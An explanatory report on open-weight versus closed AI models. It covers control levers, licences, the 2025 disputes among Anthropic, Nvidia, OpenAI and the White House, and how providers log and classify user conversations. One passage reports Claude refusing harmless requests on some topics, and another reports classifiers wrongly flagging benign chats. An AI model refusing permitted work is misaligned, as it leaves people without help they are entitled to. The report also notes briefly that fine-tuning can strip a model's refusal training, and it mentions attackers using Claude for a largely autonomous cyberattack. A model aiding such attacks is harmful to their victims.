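# Open-weight AI and the contest over who controls AI capability

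## What does publishing a model's weights change?

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights anyone can download. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them has a complete copy of the model, which they can run with suitable hardware and software. If a company keeps the weights, the model is closed, and outsiders can use it only by sending requests to machines that the company or its chosen partners run. People argue about open weights in terms of safety, science and trade, but much of the argument is about who controls a model once it exists, including who can watch, refuse, price, change or stop its use.

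Developers have published the weights of some models and withheld others throughout the history of modern machine learning. *How to Think About Open Weight Models* (2026), from the software-industry analyst firm RedMonk, starts with AlexNet, which was released with its weights in 2012. OpenAI published the weights of its first GPT model in 2018. It withheld those of GPT-2 in 2019, citing spam and offensive output among other worries, and released them nine months later. It kept GPT-3 closed, then published weights again in 2025 with gpt-oss. Meta moved from the open Llama models to a closed one, Muse Spark. Of the 96 models RedMonk was tracking in September 2026, 51% were open in some form.

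### Weights, inference and fine-tuning

A language model generates text by doing a lot of arithmetic. Software converts the user's text into numbers, combines them with the weights through many layers of multiplication and addition, and produces a score for every token (a fragment of text, often part of a word) that could come next. It picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Running a trained model this way is called inference. Inference doesn't change the weights, so a copy that has answered a million questions is identical to a fresh download.

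The file can be very large. In *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reported that Kimi K3, a model the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters (for practical purposes, weights) and takes up 1.56 terabytes. That is a little over half a byte per parameter.

Fine-tuning changes the weights through a further, much shorter round of training on new examples. It can teach a general model to draft legal documents or handle a minority language. It can also undo the training that made the model refuse dangerous requests. *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*, from the newsletter AI Central, says a light adaptation takes hours on a single high-end chip. A model of K3's size, however, would not fit on one chip.

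Businesses usually access a closed model through an API (application programming interface), which lets their software send queries to a model that someone else runs.

### One query, by three routes

A hospital that wants to use a closed model to summarise a patient's notes first needs an account, and the provider decides who gets one. The hospital then sends the notes to the provider's machines, where filters can inspect them before the model processes them. The provider may also keep a record. By default, OpenAI keeps logs for up to 30 days, or longer where the law requires, and these may include prompts, responses and the outputs of its automated classifiers. It does not train on API data unless the customer opts in. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the company retains neither prompts nor responses from eligible customers after processing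 a request, although automated safety checks still examine each one.

The provider then runs whichever version of the model it offers. The hospital cannot inspect or copy that version. The provider may sell fine-tuning as a service, but it keeps the altered weights. A second filter can block the answer before it reaches the hospital. The provider usually charges by the token, at a rate it sets.

The provider can also end the arrangement. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises customers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, after which requests to the model fail. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 in June 2026. Make, a company whose customers build automated workflows, warned in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* (2026) that any workflow still calling either model would stop working. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility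 Model (MAIAM)* (2026) traces the idea behind such arrangements to Shevlane's "structured access", in which the developer offers a capability through an interface it controls so that it can enforce its policies, monitor use and revoke permission.

Suppose the hospital self-hosts, meaning that it runs the model on hardware it owns or rents. Its engineers download the weights once and load them into a serving program. Moonshot AI's download page for K3 gives one command to install the program and another to start a server. The hospital's software then sends queries to an address on the same machine, in the format that OpenAI's API uses. Software written for a closed service may therefore need little more than a new address, although getting the hardware to run K3 is harder.

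If the hospital runs the model on its own machines, the notes never leave the building. No outside company reads or logs them, and no filter runs unless the hospital installs one. The model may still refuse some requests because its developer trained it to, but the hospital can remove those refusals by fine-tuning it. The hospital pays for machines, electricity and staff instead of tokens. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) lists stability among the gains, since a local copy stays the same version as long as its owner wants. If the hospital rents its machines, a cloud company can end the lease, but the hospital can take its copy elsewhere.

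The hospital also takes on the work that the provider used to do. *Unlocking the Weights*, by the law firm Cooley, lists access controls, monitoring, security fixes and privacy compliance, and warns that a self-hosting organisation may have no provider to indemnify it if an output causes legal trouble.

Many users of open-weight models choose a third option and pay a host, a company that runs the models on its own machines and sells access to them. For the hospital, this is much like using the closed service. The notes leave the building, and the host can log them, filter them, set the price and stop offering the model. But other hosts can run the same model, so a customer turned away by one can try another. Soon after K3's release, Willison found seven providers selling it through OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access. Most charged exactly what Moonshot did, $3 per million input tokens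 and $15 per million output tokens, so the choice of hosts had not yet lowered the price for most buyers.

### The range of release choices

Developers have more than two options. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, set out six levels, from fully closed to fully open, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses a similar scale with seven. Sorted by who ends up with control, the main choices are these:

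- Internal use only. Outsiders cannot interact with the model at all, as with Google's Flamingo.
- Limited access. The developer picks its users. Anthropic declined to make its Mythos model public because it feared that attackers would use it to find and exploit software flaws.
- Public access through an app or API. Anyone who accepts the terms and pays can send queries. Midjourney v7 is available only through its developer's own interface, Claude 4 through an API, and GPT-5 through an API that also allows some fine-tuning.
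- Weights under a restrictive licence. Anyone can download the model, but the licence forbids some uses or some users. Llama 4 and Kimi K3 belong here.
- Weights under a permissive licence. Licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 allow use, change and resale with almost no conditions. Google's Gemma 4 and OpenAI's gpt-oss carry Apache 2.0, and Zhipu AI's GLM-5 carries MIT.
- Full release. The developer adds the training data and training code, as the research groups AI2 and EleutherAI did with OLMo and Pythia.

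The largest step is from API access to downloadable weights, and developers can't reverse it because nobody can recall the copies. A developer that offers only an API can enforce its rules by refusing requests that break them. Once it releases the weights, it can enforce its rules only through the law, so a licence is only as effective as the developer's ability to find and sue those who ignore it.

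The K3 licence shows what control a developer can still try to keep after publishing a model's weights. It lets anyone run, modify and sell the model. But a company that sells access to models as a service must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use if its group's revenue exceeds $20 million over twelve months. Products with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the name "Kimi K3". Purely internal use, such as a hospital running K3 for its own staff, is exempt from both conditions, as is use through hosts that Moonshot has certified. Interconnected, a blog on Chinese technology, calls the $20 million threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it, so most commercial hosts need Moonshot's consent.

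Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* requires any company that had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out to ask Meta for a licence, a threshold that only the very largest technology firms could reach. The accompanying use policy withholds the rights to Llama 4's multimodal models (those that handle images as well as text) from individuals and companies based in the European Union. Other licences, according to Cooley, forbid using a model or its outputs to build a competing one.

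It is uncertain how well such terms would hold up in court because, as RedMonk points out, the law has not settled whether copyright covers weights. If it doesn't, licences that rest on copyright lose their legal basis. Even so, a large cloud company with a legal department has reason to comply, while an anonymous user with a downloaded copy has very little.

A licence also covers only the release it comes with, so users keep the copies they have but have no right to the next model. Moonshot attached stricter terms to K3 than to K2. Alibaba released a 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.8-Max under the Apache licence and the 2.4-trillion-parameter version under commercial restrictions.

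### Why "open source" is a disputed label

In ordinary software, source code is the text that programmers write and edit, so anyone who has it under a free licence can study and rebuild the program. A model's weights are produced by training and reveal little about how it was trained. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, therefore requires more than the weights before it calls an AI system open source. Users must be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. They must also receive the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data, though not necessarily the data itself, for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

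People disagree about that last allowance. RedMonk's *The G7 on Open Source vs Open Weights* describes a purist side, which objects that nobody can replicate a model without its data, and a pragmatic side, which answers that the datasets are enormous and their licensing is complicated. RedMonk thinks both have a point. In May 2026 the digital ministers of the G7 (2026) tried to avoid the dispute by using four labels. "Open Source AI with Open Data" requires everything to be released. "Open Source AI" requires the training code and, according to the Open Source Initiative (2026), which helped draft the text, allows data to be left out only where sharing it is legally or technically impossible. "Open Weights AI" requires only the weights and the code to run them, under an open source licence. "Weights Available AI" covers the same components but with restrictions on their use. People commonly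 call both of the last two "open-weight".

RedMonk labeled half of the 40 models in its sample that were not closed "Open Weights" and the other half "Weights Available". None qualified as open source.

Weights alone let the hospital run K3 indefinitely and adapt it, but they don't let anyone check what went into K3 or train its successor from scratch. In Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026), the computer scientist James Landay calls this kind of release "open distribution" and says it falls short of an open model.

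### Who holds each lever

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that open release "decentralizes these control levers", meaning a developer's power to gate access, monitor use and roll back a release. The table extends their idea to seven levers. The middle column assumes a host independent of the developer.

| Lever | Closed model | Open-weight model run by a host | Self-hosted open-weight model |
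|---|---|---|---|
| Observation: seeing queries and answers | Developer or its chosen host, within the limits of its data terms | Host | User |
| Refusal: turning away a person or a request | Developer, through accounts, filters and training | Host, through accounts and filters; the developer's training persists until someone alters it | User; the developer's training persists until the user alters it |
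| Price | Developer | Host, subject to competition and to any agreement the licence demands | No charge per query; the user pays for hardware, power and staff |
| Version: deciding which model answers | Developer | Host; the customer can look for another | User |
| Withdrawal: ending access | Developer, for everyone at once | Host, for its own customers only | User; a cloud company can reclaim rented machines |
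| Modification | Developer; customers only through the fine-tuning it sells | Host, and customers where the host allows it | User, within the licence |
| Resale | Developer, by contract | Host under a permissive licence; developer's consent may be necessary under a restrictive one | User under a permissive licence; developer's consent may be necessary under a restrictive one |

Publishing a model's weights also makes safety flaws harder to fix, because the developer no longer controls which version people use. A closed provider that finds a flaw can fix it for every user at once, but an open-weight developer can only publish a corrected model and hope that people switch.

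### The two claims in dispute

Landay argues that closed release gives laboratories lasting leverage, meaning the ability to change what others do by granting, pricing, monitoring or withdrawing access. In his view, a few firms that offer their models through APIs decide who gets frontier AI, at what price and with whose values built in, and customers find it harder to leave the longer they stay. The first column of the table supports him on who has these powers. It is less clear whether the leverage lasts, because threatening to withdraw a model has little effect on a customer who can switch to one nearly as good. AI Central, citing the research group Epoch AI, puts the best open-weight models about four months behind the closed frontier in June 2026.

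The other claim is that permissive release disperses this leverage. Tse and colleagues list spreading power beyond a few countries and laboratories among the main benefits of open weights. They have a stake in this claim, since Z.AI, which co-wrote the framework, publishes open-weight models. Landay, who favours openness, is more doubtful. If "open" only means downloadable, he says, "we've traded one set of closed labs for another". A developer does give up this leverage when it publishes weights under a permissive licence. But if only a few hosts and cloud companies can afford the machines that a large model needs, most users will still depend on them for access.

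## What was the 2025 dispute about?

The argument over open weights reached a wide audience in January 2025, when a Chinese company released an open-weight model that it said performed about as well as one of OpenAI's best. For the rest of the year, the heads of AI labs, a chip maker and the White House argued about it in interviews, essays and posts on X. They were often answering different questions, and nearly all had a stake in the outcome.

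### DeepSeek-R1 and the January reaction

On 20 January, DeepSeek, an offshoot of the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, released R1, a reasoning model that writes out intermediate steps before it gives an answer. DeepSeek (2025) claimed that R1 performed on a par with OpenAI's o1 in mathematics, code and reasoning, and published the weights under the permissive MIT licence. It also invited people to distil R1, which means training another model on its outputs, including outputs bought through DeepSeek's API. DeepSeek had already distilled R1 into six smaller models, and claimed that the two largest matched OpenAI's o1-mini. Few people can run a model of R1's size themselves, so DeepSeek could still sell access through its API, which charged $2.19 per million output tokens.

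Investors reacted a week later. On Monday 27 January, the chip maker Nvidia lost 17% of its market value, or close to $600 billion, which NBC DFW's *Nvidia sheds almost $600 billion in market cap* called the biggest drop ever for a US company. DeepSeek claimed to have needed far fewer of Nvidia's chips than its American rivals, and *DeepSeek just flipped the AI script in favor of open-source* (Goldman, 2025) called the irony "brutal" for OpenAI and Anthropic. President Trump said the release should be a "wake-up call" for American companies (Athrappully, 2025).

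Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, objected to people who saw R1 as a Chinese victory over the United States. In a post that Kellogg (2025) reproduced on 24 January, he wrote that the right lesson was that "Open source models are surpassing proprietary ones." His reason was that DeepSeek had built on published work, including Meta's Llama models and its programming library PyTorch, and that everyone could now build on DeepSeek's. Meta had a stake in that argument because it had published both. LeCun also went further than DeepSeek, which claimed only that R1 matched o1, a model OpenAI had previewed in September 2024.

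On 31 January a Reddit user asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, whether the company would consider publishing its research. Altman answered that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed a different open-source strategy. Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is 'on the wrong side of history'* (2025) also reports that he said not everyone at OpenAI agreed with him and that the matter was not the company's highest priority. He expected OpenAI to keep making better models, but with less of a lead than before.

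At the end of January, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that DeepSeek had done roughly what the trend in training costs predicted. He guessed that the cost of training a model of given ability falls about fourfold a year, and the American models in the comparison were about a year old. He also thought that V3, the model underneath R1, was enough weaker than they were to halve the expected training cost. Together, these two factors would have made a training bill one-eighth the size of the American one normal. R1 impressed him less than V3. It added a second stage of training, reinforcement learning, which was so new that a little spending still produced large gains, so several companies could make good reasoning models for the moment. He expected that to end quickly as spending rose. For open models it did not, since Epoch AI still put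 the best of them close to the closed frontier in June 2026.

Amodei concluded that American export controls would determine whether China also had AI smarter than almost all humans, because building it would take millions of chips. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a blog post that borrows the title of Amodei's essay, Willison pointed out that Amodei never mentioned DeepSeek's open weights. Export controls on chips can slow the training of new Chinese models, but they don't stop anyone from downloading a model whose weights are already public.

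Amodei had to convince investors that week because Anthropic was raising $3.5 billion. Big Technology (2025), Alex Kantrowitz's newsletter, reports that he made his case about DeepSeek to Lightspeed, the venture firm leading the round, while the story was breaking. Lightspeed wired $1 billion on the day Nvidia's shares fell.

### Huang and Amodei on who should build AI

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said at a press briefing in Paris on 11 June that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei says. He was answering a question about Amodei's prediction that AI could automate up to half of entry-level office jobs within five years. According to Nolan (2025), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says he disagrees with almost everything Anthropic CEO Dario*, Huang said Amodei "believes that AI is so scary that only they should do it" and thinks it is too expensive for anyone else to build. He argued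 that people who want AI to be safe should "do it in the open" and not "in a dark room".

Anthropic told Nolan that Amodei had never claimed that only Anthropic could build safe and powerful AI. It said Amodei wanted a national transparency standard for AI developers, including Anthropic, so that the public and policymakers would know models' capabilities and risks.

Huang did not say what he meant by "in the open". He might have meant published weights, published research or outside inspection, which do not always go together. A transparency standard could require companies to disclose some of their work without releasing any weights, so the two men may have disagreed less about disclosure than the exchange suggested.

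Their commercial disagreement was plainer. Amodei wanted tighter limits on chip exports to China, which would reduce Nvidia's sales, and Fortune names those limits as the cause of the companies' clash. Nvidia also stands to gain from open models, since every host, university or hospital that runs its own copy needs hardware. Just before the Paris briefing, the company announced a partnership with Mistral, a French developer known for open models. But Nvidia also profits from closed models. Axios' *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist* (2026) describes it as a major partner and supplier to both Anthropic and OpenAI. Huang therefore has a much clearer interest in unrestricted chip sales than in open models beating closed ones.

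The dispute resumed in late July, when Kantrowitz interviewed Amodei for a podcast that premiered on the 30th. Kantrowitz told Amodei that critics like Huang say he thinks only he can build AI safely, and therefore "wants to control the entire industry". "That's the most outrageous lie I've ever heard," Amodei replied, according to a transcript from The Singju Post (2025). The line about controlling the industry was Kantrowitz's paraphrase and does not appear in the Paris remarks that Nolan reported, although Huang had said that Amodei wanted only his own company to develop AI. Kantrowitz apologised in case he had Huang's words wrong, but Amodei said the words were correct and that he found their content outrageous.

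In his defence, Amodei pointed to what he calls a "race to the top", in which one company adopts a safety practice and rivals feel pressure to copy it. Anthropic had been the first to publish a responsible scaling policy, a set of rules tying stronger models to stricter safeguards. It had also published its research on how models work inside, even where keeping it secret might have helped the business. He added that the people accusing him of self-interest were far more invested in the technology than he was. Trillions of dollars of capital were backing the fastest possible development of AI, he said, while Anthropic was worth about $60 billion.

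The comparison is fair, but a smaller company can still have a lot at stake. Big Technology put Anthropic's revenue at nearly $4.5 billion a year by July, and Amodei confirmed that most of it came through the API, the business with the most to lose if customers can download a model nearly as good.

Nvidia responded with a sharper accusation than Huang's. A spokesperson told Kantrowitz that "lobbying for regulatory capture against open source will only stifle innovation" and would make AI less safe and less democratic. Regulatory capture means that a rule or regulator comes to serve the firms it governs instead of the public. The spokesperson argued that thousands of start-ups and open-source developers were already making AI safer, but cited no bill or filing in which Anthropic had asked for limits on open models. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang* (Lichtenberg,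 2025) reprinted the statement on 1 August alongside Anthropic's answer. Anthropic said it stood by its public submission in favour of export controls on chips, but did not address the complaint about open source.

OpenAI also criticized Anthropic, which several former OpenAI employees had founded. Its spokesperson told Kantrowitz that AI should benefit everyone, not only those who call it "too risky for anyone but themselves to develop safely". At the time, OpenAI was also selling closed models and competing with Anthropic for business customers.

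### Amodei's case that "open source" means less for AI

In the same interview, Amodei set out his view of open models while answering Kantrowitz's question about when Anthropic would turn a profit. He gave a hypothetical example of a company that trains a model for $100 million in 2023 and earns $200 million from it in 2024, but also spends $1 billion in 2024 training the next one. Each model pays for itself, but the company loses money every year. Amodei said that if the company stopped training new models, it would probably have a viable business with the ones it had.

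Kantrowitz objected that if the company stopped, open models would catch up and customers could switch to them. Amodei replied that open source was a "red herring".

He argued that people can read the source code of ordinary software, so many of them can work on it and their improvements add up. He was right that nobody can read a model's weights that way, which is why people say "open weights", but work on open models does add up in other ways. LeCun said DeepSeek had built on Llama. Anyone could also download DeepSeek's six distilled models and train them further.

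Amodei also argued that a model that is free to download still costs money to use, because large models are hard to run and somebody has to host them in the cloud and make them fast. When Kantrowitz began to object that an open model might be free and cheap to run, Amodei cut in, "It's not free." He was right about R1, and a model as large as Kimi K3 is even more expensive to run. The expense is less of an obstacle for the small distilled models. And although customers must pay someone for computing, they need not pay the developer.

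Finally, he said, closed laboratories were starting to sell much of what people want weights for. Customers could fine-tune closed models through cloud companies, and Anthropic was looking at ways to let them examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. That may be enough for a customer who only wants a better-adapted model, but the laboratory keeps control because it can withdraw the service. Kantrowitz had opened the interview by reminding Amodei that Anthropic cut off Windsurf, a coding start-up, from its best models when it learned that OpenAI planned to buy the company.

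Amodei therefore thought that all that mattered about a rival model was whether it was better than Anthropic's at important tasks. Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, an Anthropic customer, had a similar view. He told Kantrowitz that business users, especially coders, gain from being six months or a year ahead of the state of the art. That supports Amodei on quality, but it also means that Anthropic has to outperform its rivals with every release. Kantrowitz noted that, without an application that people use out of habit, Anthropic risks losing customers to any better model.

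Some reports overstated Amodei's argument. Lichtenberg reported him as saying that there can be no open-source development of AI as companies now build it. In the transcript, Amodei says that the benefits of open source don't "quite work in the same way", and he says nothing there about open models being dangerous.

### Washington and OpenAI move towards open weights

A week before the podcast, on 23 July, the Trump administration had come out in support of open-weight AI. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) has a section headed "Encourage Open-Source and Open-Weight AI", and FedScoop (2025) called it a strong endorsement. The administration wrote that the country needed "leading open models founded on American values". It reasoned that open models had "geostrategic" value because they might become global standards in parts of business and in academic research. The plan did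 not itself change any law, and the Open Source Initiative's *White House releases AI Action Plan, includes Open Source* treats it as a blueprint for future actions.

The administration's reason is somewhat at odds with the usual case for open weights, which is that the developer gives up control. The administration expected some influence to remain after release, because a model carries the values its developer trained into it and people who build products around one family of models have some reason to stay with it. After R1, the worry was that this family might be Chinese. The White House cared about which country's models the world would build on, although LeCun had told people six months earlier to stop viewing R1 as a matter of national competition.

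By April, OpenAI's plan to release an open model was public. Industry insiders told Fortune (2025) that the reasons included DeepSeek, but also business customers who wanted the flexibility and transparency of open models, and a shrinking lead that made a wholly closed approach harder to justify. In August, OpenAI released gpt-oss under a permissive licence, after testing how dangerous an attacker could make it by fine-tuning.

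The release was a different strategy, as Altman had promised, but the change was limited. OpenAI kept GPT-5, its flagship model that summer, behind the API. A customer who insisted on running a model in-house could now choose one from OpenAI instead of DeepSeek or Meta, and OpenAI could hope to sell that customer a stronger model later. The release is good evidence that a closed laboratory saw an advantage in publishing a model below its best, but it is little evidence of whether OpenAI would have published its best model.

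### The charge of regulatory capture

On 13 October, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, published the essay "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear". He wrote that he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading and compared it to "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". His requests were fairly mild. According to 404 Media's summary, he wanted companies to be open about what they are building and to listen to people's concerns.

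David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, answered on X the next day. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) quotes him accusing Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and calling the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem". The reasoning is that a large company can afford lawyers and safety teams while a start-up may not be able to, so rules that apply to both protect the large one. *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target* (Lee, 2025) points out that Sacks is a venture capitalist. Venture capitalists make their money from start-ups.

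Sacks was complaining about state laws and start-ups. The posts that Pietsch and Lee quote do not mention open weights, although people often cite them as if they did. A badly drafted state law can hurt both a start-up that sells a closed product and a laboratory that gives its weights away. The start-up may lack the staff to comply, while the laboratory may be unable to comply however much it spends, if the law requires it to monitor users it cannot see.

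Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* that a week later Amodei also rebutted the accusation and aligned himself with Vice President JD Vance, while LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman defended the company. Anthropic had good commercial reasons to play down the quarrel, since it sold to businesses that value stability and was arguing with the government that sets its rules. It had still disagreed with the administration on some policies, and Amodei had told Kantrowitz in July that officials were upset with Anthropic for opposing a moratorium on AI regulation and supporting export controls.

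LeCun brought open models back into the dispute in November. Anthropic had just reported that attackers used its Claude model to carry out a cyberattack with almost no human oversight, and Senator Chris Murphy responded by calling for tougher regulation of AI. The Decoder reports that LeCun accused companies like Anthropic of using questionable studies to stoke fear so that strict rules would shut out open-source competitors.

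He was making one claim about effects and another about motives, and they need different evidence. Anyone can check the effect of a proposed rule by reading it and asking whether a developer that has published its weights could comply. Motive is harder to establish. The attack itself gave no reason to limit open models, since the attackers had used a closed one. But a company may warn about a danger because the danger is real and still profit from the rules that follow, so showing that Anthropic would gain from a rule does not show that its study was wrong.

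LeCun still worked for Meta when he wrote, but he was reportedly preparing to leave, so his own interests were changing. His start-up, AMI Labs, raised about $1 billion in March 2026 on the thesis that the language models OpenAI and Anthropic sell are a dead end, and TNW warns that he is "not a neutral observer". He has kept to his position. Belshaw (2026) published a transcript of LeCun's keynote at the UN's Open Source Week in *On the importance of Open Source AI*, and took from it that fears about AI are being exaggerated, probably so that regulation will destroy open alternatives.

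### Three questions in one argument

Participants in the 2025 dispute conflated at least three questions: whether open models are dangerous, whether they can compete with closed ones, and who should decide what gets built and released. An answer to one doesn't settle the others. For example, someone could think open models are dangerous because they compete very well, while a person who thinks they're harmless could still want an elected government, not a company, to set the terms of release.

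People often mentioned fear, but they discussed danger least. Clark was afraid of advanced AI, whether open or closed. Nvidia asserted that open developers make AI safer, and LeCun distrusted the studies that said AI was dangerous. None of them compared the harm done with open models to the harm done with closed ones.

There was more evidence to draw on in the argument about competition, including test results, prices and revenues. LeCun said open models were winning, Altman admitted that his lead had shrunk, and Amodei said that openness made no difference. If Amodei believed open models were no special threat to his business, he had little commercial reason to get them banned, and Nvidia's accusation against him looks weaker. But a chief executive who was worried about them would have said the same thing to a journalist in July and to investors in January, so we can't tell from his statements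 whether he was worried.

Few of the speakers said directly who should make decisions about AI. Huang attacked the idea that one company should build AI alone, a view Amodei denied holding. Sacks objected to state-level rules, and Anthropic wanted a national disclosure standard. The White House wanted American open models to spread. A permissive licence lets whoever downloads a model make many of these decisions, but the speakers spent more time arguing about who should not be in charge than about whether downloaders should have that power.

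Their statements are good evidence of what each of them wanted and stood to gain, but not of how closed or open release affects users, because almost nobody in the dispute measured that.

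## What do closed laboratories learn from users' queries?

Closed laboratories could have supplied some of the evidence missing from the 2025 dispute, because they keep records of how people use their models. These records, called telemetry, include queries, answers, accounts, times and locations. A laboratory can use them to train better models, see what its customers are building, find and ban people who break its rules, and report on misuse that outsiders cannot observe. Each use gives the laboratory some leverage, although the public evidence for the training use is thin.

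### What providers record and how long they keep it

Providers record much more than the text of a conversation. The US privacy policy that OpenAI brought into force in September 2026 covers prompts, files, images, audio, video, device details, location, usage logs and contacts from the user's address book, according to a summary by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes in companies' terms. OpenAI also holds the advertising history and interests of people on its Free and Go plans, and uses them to target advertisements. Anthropic carries no advertisements, but the range of data it collects has grown along with its products. According to its *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, the July 2026 version added the data that Claude exchanges with connected apps and the information people supply when Anthropic asks them to confirm their age or identity.

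How long a provider keeps a conversation depends on the product and on what the user has agreed to. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and *How long do you store my organization's data?* give the terms for Claude, and OpenAI gives those for the API. The Gemini figures come from a less authoritative source, Intelligibberish's *AI Privacy Audit February 2026* (2026).

| Service | Usual retention | Main exceptions | Use in training |
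|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, consumer plans | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | Up to 5 years if the user allows training; up to 2 years if flagged | If the user allows it |
| Claude API | Up to 30 days | Up to 2 years if flagged; none under a zero-retention contract | Only with the customer's permission |
| ChatGPT, consumer plans | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | Longer for legal, fraud or security reasons | Unless the user opts out |
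| OpenAI API | Up to 30 days | Longer for legal or safety reasons; none under zero retention | Only if the customer opts in |
| Gemini, consumer version | 18 months, adjustable | Up to 3 years if a person reviews the chat | By default |

In August 2025, Anthropic began asking users on its Free, Pro and Max plans whether it could train its models on their chats, including those in its programming tool, Claude Code. Until then, it had not trained on consumer chats by default. According to *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), if users agreed, Anthropic could keep their new and resumed chats for five years instead of 30 days. Existing users had until 8 October to decide, and after that they had to choose before they could continue using Claude. Anthropic presents this as a choice, while Intelligibberish lists Claude as training on chats by default. Users can change their minds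 later, but Anthropic doesn't remove their chats from models it has already trained. The change did not apply to businesses or API customers.

### Classifiers and human reviewers

Both companies first screen conversations with classifiers, which are models that score a conversation for signs of fraud, hacking or other banned uses. A bad score can lead the company to block an answer, keep the conversation longer, or alert staff to it.

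Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says that, by default, no employee can read stored conversations with the company's strongest models. If a classifier flags a conversation, a small group of approved reviewers may open it, and they cannot alter the log that records each access. OpenAI also lets staff review flagged content in some cases. If its software identifies an image as possible child sexual abuse, OpenAI keeps the image for manual review, even when the customer has a zero-retention agreement.

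Classifiers flag some harmless conversations and miss some worrying ones. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) compared Anthropic's classifiers with a second model's judgement of the same conversations. The classifiers wrongly flagged people who wanted help with a CV, programmers asking about network security, and players discussing the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters. They flagged only 31% of the conversations in one group that the second model rated as worrying, in which users asked for unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes. Under Anthropic's terms, an automated flag is enough for the company to keep a consumer chat for two years and the chat's safety scores for seven, so it could keep a harmless chat that was flagged by mistake.

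### How laboratories summarise millions of conversations

No team could read all of this traffic, so Anthropic built Clio, which it now calls Anthropic Insights, to summarise it. A model first writes a short description of each conversation, such as what the user wanted done, and leaves out personal details. Clio converts these descriptions into lists of numbers, with similar descriptions getting similar numbers, and uses them to group the descriptions into clusters. It discards clusters that come from too few accounts. Another model gives each remaining cluster a title and a short summary, and a final check removes any summary that still contains private information. Staff browse the results as a map or a tree of topics.

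Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 invented conversations whose topics they already knew, and it put 94% of them in the right category. They estimated that analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so a provider can afford to do this often.

When Anthropic uses Clio to look for misuse, it removes some of these protections. It turns off the minimum cluster size and the final privacy check, and a few authorised staff can trace a result back to an account. These safety runs also cover some API traffic, which Anthropic's published usage figures leave out.

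OpenAI used a similar approach for the largest public study of chatbot use. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) draws on one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations. Software removed personal details and models sorted the messages by topic and purpose, so none of the researchers read them. The share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% a year later. Nearly 80% of use was for practical guidance, looking for information or writing. Programming made up only 4.2%, and relationships and personal reflection 1.9%.

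The researchers left out business customers, deleted conversations, people who had opted out of training, and accounts OpenAI had banned. The results are therefore a good guide to ordinary consumer use but can't show how often people misuse ChatGPT.

### Does usage data make better models?

Anthropic told users in 2025 that sharing their chats would help future models improve at coding, analysis and reasoning, and would make its safety classifiers more accurate. OpenAI says user data helps it understand people's needs and preferences. Neither company included a measurement of the benefit in these statements.

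In 2022, OpenAI made InstructGPT by training versions of GPT-3 largely on prompts that people had typed into its API, using answers and rankings from paid workers. The workers preferred the output of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to that of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The users' prompts were clearly useful, but the experiment didn't show how much of the improvement came from them rather than from the workers, whom a rival could also hire.

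A laboratory can also learn from chats without training on them. Willison, in *Clio*, quotes a member of Anthropic's team who said they looked for topics on which Claude refused harmless requests, then paid people to write new examples on those topics and generated others with a model. A developer with no users would have to guess which topics needed new examples.

The advantage may not be very large. Anthropic competed with OpenAI for years before it began training on consumer chats, and it still needs customers' permission to train on the API traffic that brings in most of its revenue. Open-weight models have also stayed close behind closed ones, although this is weaker evidence because DeepSeek and Moonshot sell access to their own models and can collect telemetry too. Still, Anthropic presumably expected some benefit when it asked millions of people to let it keep their chats for longer.

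### Knowledge of what customers build

Usage data also has commercial value. Tamkin and colleagues write that competition discourages providers from publishing it because rivals could use it to learn about the providers' users. Web and mobile app development accounted for more than 10% of the Claude conversations they studied. Chatterji and colleagues found that 4.2% of ChatGPT messages were about programming, and compared this with an earlier estimate of 33% for work-related Claude conversations. The samples are not directly comparable, but the difference would interest anyone deciding whether to build a coding product.

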